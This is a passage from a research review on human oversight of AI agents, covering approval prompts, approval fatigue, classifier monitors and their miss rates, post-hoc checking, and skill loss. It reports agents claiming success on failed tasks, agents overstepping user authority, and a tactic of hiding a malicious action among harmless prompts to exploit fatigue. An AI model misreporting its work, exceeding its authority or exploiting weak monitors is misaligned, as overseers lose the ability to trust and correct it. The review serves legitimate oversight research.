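| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, with file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
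| The above, plus the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last design shows above the buttons that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. It doesn't show whether this breaks the user's instruction, so the person still has to judge that.

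Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design. The better prompts also took twice as long as the short description, and people found them more tiring. The volunteers had good reason to make that effort because half the requests were unsafe, but office workers whose agent is nearly always right have much less reason to.

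### Whether people refuse when they should

Yan tested refusal with 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, of which 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, so participants should have had little trouble understanding what they were approving.

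People who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Only 21% of them let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but 35% let it read their bank transactions, and 88% let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since a traveller may be glad of a call to the airport even if the task didn't include one. The 60% therefore probably understates how often people block actions they object to.

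Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the prompts came. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach.

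Yan's experiment does not establish why. People may have felt that anything reaching them had already passed a check because they had set the rules themselves. The comparison is also not fully randomised, because Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group that wrote rules. The result still suggests a weakness in settings pages full of "ask" options.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

In early 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts. By August, the company put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

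Users may well approve prompts without reading them, but a high approval rate alone can't show that they do. If 97 of every 100 requests deserve approval, a perfectly attentive user approves 97% of them, which is hard to distinguish from the 100% approved by someone who never reads a prompt. Akhawe and Felt made the same point about browser warnings: people may click through a warning because they ignored it or because they read it and judged it a false alarm. A high approval rate doesn't prove trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software should not treat it as permission to stop asking.

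The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently do push back when a question seems worth answering. But users often reject a plan just because they want a different approach, while they usually reject a command because something is wrong with it.

Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them actions known to be wrong and measuring the share they stop, called the *catch rate*. Mitchell and colleagues recommend routinely planting such errors in agents' ordinary output to check reviewers. Measuring how often people refuse harmless requests is equally necessary, because a person who denies everything has a perfect catch rate but makes the agent useless.

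*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, proposes a stricter measurement. Before approving, the operator types a prediction of what the agent will do, and the researcher compares it with what the agent then does. The planted misbehaviour includes changed parameters, swapped actions and misleading summaries. The method would distinguish people who understood a request from those who refused it on a hunch. Typing a prediction also makes people think about the action before they approve it, so without a comparison group the results would overstate how well ordinary prompts work. Sabri's design includes a comparison group that simply clicks.

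Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was about to make an automatic alternative the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had little to lose, because they were in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk. Browser research shows that this matters. In one laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt review, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. The drop from 17% to 5% may be partly because testers who reach a fiftieth prompt differ from the rest, perhaps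 by clicking faster. Still, higher stakes would have to change the 13.6% figure enormously to make it reassuring.

People probably miss unsafe requests partly because they are rare. In visual search tasks such as screening baggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they get used to finding nothing and stop looking sooner. The experiments on agents roughly fit this pattern. People caught 45% of unsafe requests with Hossain and colleagues' short description, where half the requests were unsafe, and 60% in Yan's experiment, where seven of 18 were. They caught 13.6% in Anthropic's, where a whole session contained a single dangerous command. But these experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and prompts, and nobody has yet varied only how often an agent goes wrong. A good agent will rarely make errors in real use, so Anthropic's figure is the most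 relevant of the three despite its flaws.

### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic's remedy is *auto mode*, in which a classifier model decides whether to allow or block actions instead of the user. In the early-2026 version, as Anthropic describes it, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check, as do edits within the user's project. Everything else goes to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length about whatever it has flagged.

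The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get a command approved. It also removes the contents of web pages and files, which might contain hostile instructions. After the classifier blocks three commands in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

| Test | Quick judgement only | With the longer reasoning |
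|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

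Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 115 of 142 actions that overstepped the user's authority (81%) and blocked 20% of legitimate ones. Some of the missed actions never reach the classifier, but it still missed 70% of the overstepping actions that did reach it. The testers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work. The results do show that the classifier is weakest where an instruction is vague, and people often give vague instructions.

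In the August study, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Only six testers refused a command that the classifier would have allowed. That month, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it said it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its engineers had earlier conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action.

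The 89% may not carry over to office work. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, unlike a rebooking for the wrong day. If the classifier for browser agents also ignores the contents of web pages, it would receive the instruction to rebook for the same day and the click on "Confirm change", but not the date beside the button, which the passenger can see. Human review is still useful for errors of this kind, and a classifier may help most by handling the prompts that nobody needs to see, so that people can save their attention for the others.

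### How often to ask

Zhou and colleagues treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. The eight people in their first study mostly followed the same cycle when supervising agents. They looked at the result (*confirm*), went back through the steps to find the first error (*diagnose*), told the agent how to fix it (*correct*), and waited while it repeated the work from that point (*redo*). Seven of the eight disliked being asked to confirm only at the end. But checking every step is hardly better, and one participant said they would rather do the task themselves.

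The model finds the schedule that takes the least time. It needs each step's chance of success and the time that each part of the cycle takes. For any stretch of work between two checks, the expected time is the sum of:

- the time to confirm the result;
- the chance that every step was right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task;
- for each step that could be the first to go wrong, the chance of that happening, multiplied by the time to diagnose, correct and redo the work and then finish the task.

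The chance that every step was right is the product of each step's chance of being right. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, to find the best place for each earlier check.

A simplified calculation shows how much the value of a check depends on the agent's accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' shopping task, the agent takes eight steps of 20 seconds each and gets each one right 87.5% of the time. There is a 41% chance of an error in the first four steps, in which case a check after step four saves the 80 seconds the agent would otherwise waste on the last four. The average saving is 33 seconds, so the check is worthwhile if confirming takes ten seconds. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the average saving falls to 3 seconds, which is less than the time spent confirming.

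Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it went wrong late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks.

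Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that a person who checks a step can tell whether it is right. That was fair in the experiment, where six of every seven tasks contained an error and people knew to look for one, but it is much less safe when errors are rare. The model also includes only time, so a mistaken click on "Confirm change" counts the same as any other step that needs redoing. They suggest adding money and risk in future, along with compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

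Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops the assumption that the reviewer is reliable. In the simulation, a guard scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person catches everything until they reach their capacity, a set number of reviews. Each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

A guard that sends too few actions to a person for approval lets dangerous ones through unseen, but sending too many tires the person out. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best guard sent about 64% of actions for review, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through. When every action was sent for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

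An attacker can exploit approval fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard escalated 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks of this kind, and that Anthropic and Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core weakness.

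Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has measured. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught about 17%, while Turan's reviewer catches everything, which suggests that the curve starts too high. The testers' results do support its downward slope. Yan's experiment offers less support. For a third group, a model filtered out eight harmless actions, leaving ten prompts instead of 18, and this group blocked slightly less overreach than people who saw all 18. But 18 prompts in a couple of minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

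### An illustration with 500 prompts

Suppose an agent asks for approval 500 times and five of the actions are wrong. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the person never refuses a correct action and is equally likely to catch each wrong one. The catch rates come from the experiments above, which involved different tasks.

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Wrong actions stopped, on average | Chance that at least one gets through | Share of all prompts approved |
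|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A perfect reviewer | 5 | 0% | 99.00% |
| 76% | Hossain and colleagues, consequence spelled out | 3.8 | 75% | 99.24% |
| 60% | Yan, approving every action | 3 | 92% | 99.40% |
| 14% | Anthropic, all testers | 0.7 | Over 99.9% | 99.86% |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 0.25 | Over 99.9% | 99.95% |

A perfect reviewer and one who misses nearly every error have almost the same approval rate, so an employer who monitored only that rate would learn almost nothing about how well a reviewer catches errors. Even a reviewer who catches three-quarters of the errors will usually let at least one through, which is tolerable for a draft email but may not be for a bank transfer.

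The 500 prompts would also take about two and a quarter hours at the 16 seconds each that people spent on Hossain and colleagues' short description, and more than four and a half hours at the 33 seconds they spent when the prompt spelled out the consequence.

Now suppose the agent asks about only 50 of the 500 actions, chosen to include four of the five wrong ones. If people catch 17% of errors in their first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, as Anthropic's testers roughly did, they stop 0.7 wrong actions on average. If the agent asks about all 500 in one sitting and the errors are spread evenly, they stop 0.3. Asking less often is better here, but most of the wrong actions go through either way.

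With only 50 prompts, the agent can spell out the consequence in each one. If users caught 76% of the four bad prompts, they would stop about three of the five wrong actions in under half an hour. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people would still catch 76% when only four prompts in 50 are bad, instead of half of them.

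## Full autonomy: watching the agent and checking its work afterwards

Under full autonomy the agent doesn't ask for approval, so a wrong action goes ahead unless somebody stops it. This covers three very different arrangements: a person can watch the agent live with a stop button at hand, do something else and check the work afterwards, or not check at all.

If the agent selects the wrong day in the flight task, a passenger who is watching has a chance to stop it while the old booking still exists. A passenger who checks an hour later has to hope that the airline will change it back, and one who never checks finds out at the airport. Products tend to offer these three levels of oversight as a single setting because they can't make users watch the screen.

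### What watching involves

When users supervise an agent with a stop button instead of approval prompts, doing nothing counts as consent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used the same rule in an experiment with websites designed to manipulate their visitors. Participants watched a recording of an agent at work, and letting the video continue counted as approval.

To stop a wrong click, a person has to be looking at the right part of the screen, recognise the mistake and react in time. An agent may select a date and click "Confirm change" a few seconds later, and the person could easily spend those seconds reading the departure time. A stop button is more useful against damage that builds up slowly, such as when an agent deletes messages one by one.

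Watching is also slow. Each step took 20 seconds in Zhou and colleagues' shopping task. At that speed, a job of 250 steps, about the average in OSWorld 2.0, would take 83 minutes to watch. A skilled person needs about 96 minutes to do a typical task from that test by hand, so a user who watched the whole job would save only about 13 minutes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who found that babysitting an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone.

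### Why people stop watching

The classic experiment on automation complacency is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants in a simple flight simulator kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel, while automation monitored the engine gauges. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed at either 56% or 87.5% throughout for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

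When the automation's reliability was constant, people caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% when its reliability kept changing. This difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people caught nearly all the malfunctions whether or not the reliability changed.

Complacency therefore seems to require a machine that behaves consistently and a person who has something else to do. Computer-use agents create both conditions. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu et al., 2026) describes working on other things in parallel as one way these agents make people more efficient. Someone who answers email while an agent fills in a form is in much the same position as the participants with the joystick.

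A low catch rate doesn't prove that the participants were complacent. A person doing three tasks at once has to ration their attention, and even the best possible rationing would miss some malfunctions. This distinction doesn't help anyone who relies on live watching as a safeguard, because the error goes through whether the watcher was careless or sensibly busy.

### Evidence from partially automated cars

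Millions of people already supervise a machine that is usually right when they drive a partially automated car (SAE level 2).

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies of partially automated cars, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. When the system was on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as using a phone. Their mental workload did not differ significantly from that of manual driving.

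In these results, partial automation did not measurably reduce drivers' workload, and drivers' gaze shifted away from the road. Both findings fit poorly with the usual argument for partial automation, which is that it frees attention drivers can use to look for hazards.

Familiarity may make this worse. In two of the studies, drivers with experience of the system gave more attention to other tasks while it was on. In a third, which followed ten drivers for four weeks, people handled their phones more under automation, but only in the later part of the driving. But a study of 30 drivers over six to eight weeks found no difference in how often they used their hands for something else.

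Many drivers look away even though they can die if they stop paying attention, so it would be surprising if people watched an agent fill in a refund form more closely. Vasta and Biondi compared where drivers looked and what they did, and excluded studies that looked only at how drivers take over. Their analysis supports the claim that supervisors' attention drifts, but does not show how many errors they miss as a result.

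### Reviewing the plan or stopping the action

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how people supervise these agents in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. They are not the group that built the OS-MAP scale. Forty-eight people supervised agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how the person and agent divided the work and how involved the person was. The comparison also covered action confirmation, so it spans two of the three autonomy levels.

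Strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than whether they corrected it once it was visible. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people who had a plan were not correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 tasks include a problematic action, and that the person watching stops 40% of these actions, so 12 go through. If reviewing a plan halves the number of problematic actions and the person still stops 40%, only six go through. To get the same result from better watching alone, the person would have to stop 70%. Given how people behave in cars and simulators, it should be much easier for a designer to add plan review than to get people to watch that much better.

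Chen and colleagues also found that whether people intervened depended on recognising that a risky moment called for judgement, not only on having a control available. For example, an agent ticking a box for travel insurance looks much the same on screen as one ticking a box for a window seat. Highlighting the insurance box might help people notice the difference, but a more prominent stop button would not. No strategy was best overall on subjective measures, and people's trust depended on the context.

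The result is limited because 48 people is a small sample for comparing four strategies, and Chen and colleagues describe the link between plans and fewer problems only as an association. A plan also helps only if it is specific and the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, so they don't have to check what it did.

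### How developers supervise their agents

That observation comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 developers who use coding agents at work. The developers oversaw their agents in four ways: they restricted the agent before giving it a task, planned the task with it, monitored it while it ran, and reviewed the result.

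Live monitoring was the weakest of the four. Most of the developers never examined the agent's reasoning on their own initiative and only glanced at its logs. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan. Afterwards they found the agent's code hard to review, so they took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users, and 12 of the 17 participants work at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The researchers expect other people to find oversight harder. That seems right for office work, where an agent's user typically has no test suite and has never had to review someone else's work line by line.

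### Checking finished work

Someone who checks the agent's work afterwards doesn't have to stay alert for an hour and can take as long as they like. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington tested how well this works in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that shows its plan, a text log of every action, and screenshots.

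In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, watch the agent, take over the browser and check the answer, but many attempts still ended with the wrong result.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The order included side dishes, and the log listed three items when the agent had added two |
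| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually did not scroll down to the section on appetisers |
| Compare annual passes with day tickets for a family at an aquarium | 10 of 12 | The agent most often guessed a child's price that it could not find |

In the aquarium task, the agent guessed the price in six attempts. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The person with the pizza order read the log and believed it, although they could have opened the cart with one click.

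Like the missed 12:30 flight, the skipped recipes leave no trace in the log, so even a patient reader would not find the gap.

In the second study, the researchers compared three ways of summarising finished tasks: a flowchart of the process, a written answer with each claim linked to a screenshot, and a "specification" of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification. Each design was used with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. The specification also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task on average, including time spent thinking aloud.

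People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, because an agent can follow one and still misread a number. The flowchart, which drew the most attention to the process, did worst.

The third study compared the ordinary log with a new display that combined the specification, highlighted screenshots and links to the websites. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with each display. Half the answers were wrong.

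| | Ordinary log | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per task, when people correctly spotted a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they did miss an error, they were more confident that they hadn't missed one. All three effects are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

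The new display made checking faster but did not help people catch more errors. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either the ordinary log or the new display, according to counts worked back from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues publish. The gain of four percentage points in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people wrongly rejected with the ordinary log.

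A likely reason is that the ticks beside each requirement came from the agent's own account. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's log, so if the log wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. People using the more attractive display were therefore checking the agent's work against its own claims.

A catch rate of 54% is also close to a best case. Participants knew their job was to judge the answers, half of which were wrong. They had a browser, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life.

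### Errors that look fine

Whether people check an agent's work properly depends a great deal on whether something looks broken. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes passed them despite a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

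Most of them did check something. Some ran generic checks that would have given the same result with or without the defect. Others never produced the evidence that would have exposed it, and some had that evidence but misread it. On a reimbursement claim, a generic check that every box contains a number would miss a wrong total, which adding up the receipts could reveal.

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several remembered checking less after a run of good results. One started paying full attention again only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. Some had deliberately decided that a low-stakes task didn't deserve the effort, but that decision depends on knowing before checking which tasks have gone wrong.

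Mittal and colleagues sorted complaints from 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 kinds of failure and asked 73 experienced users about them. The kinds that users rated as most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. Users who had never experienced a given failure thought it harder to notice than users who had. These ratings are opinions, and users can't report a failure they never noticed, so the survey probably undercounts unnoticed failures, which are the ones that matter here.

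### Why the agent's own report is a weak check

The easiest way to check an agent's work is to read its closing message. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable that message is by running an agent built on the Qwen 3.7 Plus model on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld. The agent failed 71 tasks. It claimed success on 64 of these, ran out of steps on six, and was stopped by a content filter on one. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

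The agent claimed success in 331 runs and had succeeded in 267 of them (80.7%), which is close to its 80.3% success rate across all runs. Its claim of success therefore gave a person almost no additional information about whether it had succeeded. Artificial Analysis also found that agents running leading models on office tasks reported most of their flawed work as complete.

Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, so the agent may have been right to claim success on a few of the 71 tasks it was graded as failing. Those errors could change the exact figures, but they can't explain why an agent that fails a fifth of its tasks never reports a failure.

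Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that the agent was strategically deceiving anyone. It was often more candid in its working notes than in its final message. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later reported that the task was done. Such phrases appeared in 83% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful ones. The log therefore contains signs of trouble that the summary leaves out, although failed runs are also longer, so such phrases have more chances to appear.

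The same system did much better at judging tasks before starting them. A separate first stage inspected the computer without changing anything and refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks, with no false refusals. For the flight task, an agent that first checks whether the airline has any seats left that day could be more dependable on that point than one that reports the outcome at the end.

### The case for replacing the human watcher

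If people watch badly and check imperfectly, perhaps we should rely on tests, undo and automatic monitors instead. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that human oversight will always be necessary because failure is an ordinary part of how agents work. The premise is right, but the conclusion also depends on people catching the failures, and the evidence is against that when they watch live.

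Tests work where a program can check the result without relying on the agent. After a rebooking, a short program could read the new ticket from the airline's system and compare its date with today's. It would catch the wrong-day error every time, whereas a bored person might miss it. It would not catch a pre-ticked insurance box unless somebody had thought to check for one beforehand. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* also passed their automatic checks, so passing a test rules out only the errors that the test covers.

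Websites can help in a similar way. In *EnvOS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had to choose a clinic on a site where the details changed without notice after it had read them. The agent succeeded in all ten runs when the site's final review step showed the current details, and failed in all ten when it didn't. Asking a person to approve the choice would probably have helped little, since they would have seen the same outdated details.

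Automatic monitors can do the live watching. Kumar and colleagues built one, CURA, that raises an alarm when a run starts to look unlike successful ones, for example because the agent keeps changing its approach or returning to the same screens. It detected 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised a false alarm in 6.6% of successful runs. If those rates held across all 361 runs, it would raise about 30 true alarms and 19 false ones. A person who looked only at the 49 flagged runs would find more failures than one who read all 361 closing messages.

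Using the alarm to trigger a stronger model raised the number of tasks the agent completed from 290 to 305. But CURA is weak at detecting failures that happen quickly and with few signs of trouble, and cases where the agent is mistaken about the facts. For example, if an agent misread the date and booked without hesitation, the run would look like a success.

Other AI models can also supervise an agent. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five of them on 87 agent runs and replayed the runs to estimate how much damage their interventions prevented. The best two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prevented a net 29.1 and 27.5 points of damage. They also reasoned far more at each checkpoint than GPT-6.1 Sol did at its highest effort setting. GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of the 25 runs that were going well, but its mistaken interventions did almost no harm in that environment.

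Undo is the most attractive of the three replacements because it works whatever the cause of the error. But somebody still has to notice the error in time, and undo rarely reverses the effects on other people. A user can restore a deleted file, but cannot undo sending a wrong quotation that a client has already read. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) stresses that clients, coworkers and others may bear the effects of an action without having seen the request behind it, and may have no way to challenge the action. The user's undo button is of little use to them. They need a record of who authorised the action and who can put it right.

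Deciding what counts as a good result is harder to hand over to software. The aquarium in the Microsoft study charges different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed, one could reasonably have wanted the average, another the maximum and another the weekend price. Others changed their goal after seeing what the agent had found, or decided that five recipes out of six were enough. No test could have settled these questions in advance, because the participants hadn't settled them. A person who comes back to finished work is often more useful for deciding whether the result is good enough than for inspecting it for errors.

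### When not checking is reasonable

Checking all of an agent's work takes a lot of time. Participants in the third Microsoft study took just under four minutes per task and caught 54% of the wrong answers. If an agent fails 20% of its tasks, as Kumar and colleagues' did, a person who checks at the same speed and catches the same share of errors would find one failure about every nine tasks, or every 35 minutes. If the agent fails 2%, finding one would take nearly six hours, and probably longer, because people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

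A user who doesn't check a reliable agent's list of recipes is behaving sensibly, because a mistake there would matter less than the time spent checking. Checking is worthwhile when a missed failure would be a greater loss than that time, as a lost refund of several hundred pounds would be for most people.

A user who never checks the agent's work doesn't find out how often it fails, and so can't do this calculation. Occasional spot checks give only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. Someone who checks 20 tasks and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 14%, even if the checks catch every failure. If each check has a 54% chance of catching a failure, the limit rises to about 26%.

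A better check of the agent's work is more useful than a longer one. For example, a user can open the airline's own booking page in a few seconds, and the date on it doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote.

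## Skill loss from delegated work

Checking an agent's work often takes much of the skill needed to do it. Although anyone can see that a booking has the wrong date, a person has to know the depreciation rules to see that a tax form applies the wrong one. If people lose that kind of skill over months of delegating, their checks will get worse even when they try just as hard.

"Skill loss" can mean three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A practised skill can fade, as when a bookkeeper who hasn't closed a year's accounts by hand for a long time forgets the steps. A novice may never acquire a skill because an agent did the work they would have learned from. People can also lose case knowledge, what they know about a particular customer, file or system, such as the fact that one supplier always sends two invoices for one delivery. They can often rebuild case knowledge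 from the records in an afternoon. A faded skill takes practice to restore, and someone who never learned it has to start from the beginning.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of skill loss is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She considered industrial plants and cockpits where a machine does the routine work and a person handles whatever goes wrong.

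Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator has to take unusual actions and needs more skill than routine operation required. But operators kept their skills through routine operation, which the machine now does.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. According to Bainbridge, an expert who has only watched the process for a long time may control it like a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy control.

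Thinking skills also depend on practice. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Operators also need time to learn what the process is currently doing, and manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

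Written procedures can't make up for lost skill, because they can't cover every possibility. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The systems that work best may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

Some of Bainbridge's argument depends on speed, which seldom matters in office work, but her central point does not. If an agent handles the easy 95% of a job, the person is left with the hard 5% and gets much less practice, however much time they have. Bainbridge supported her argument with examples and did not measure how much skill operators lose.

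### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The experimenters removed different parts of the automation and scored the pilots' performance.

Pilots retained their hand-flying skills well. During the arrival, they strayed from their assigned altitude in one of 48 cases with the autopilot on and five of 48 when flying by hand, but the difference was not significant.

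The 16 pilots did much worse at the thinking tasks. Without the flight computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Only one flew the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a navigation error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still tune the equipment and reach a beacon, but their serious errors came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next.

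The experimenters also turned off the automatic warnings and made instruments fail.

| Faulty instrument | Said that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

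Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many failed to identify the problem or act in time. Half of them set off the stall warning at least four times during the airspeed failure.

This is bad news for office workers, because the skills the pilots kept are of little use to them. An agent keeps track of long procedures and spots odd figures for the worker, and these tasks are much closer to the ones the pilots did badly.

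Nobody had tested the pilots in this experiment before they began to rely on automation, so the results can't show how much skill they had lost or whether automation was the cause. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues makes it more plausible that the pilots' skills had faded. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and found the same split between hand skills and thinking skills.

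Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation does, which would be encouraging for people who supervise agents. However, the pilots may have made errors in the simulator because they were distracted at the time rather than because they had lost skill.

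### Doctors who search for polyps with AI

The most widely discussed evidence that AI erodes expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called polyps. The AI marks suspected polyps on the screen, and the doctor does everything else. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancer.

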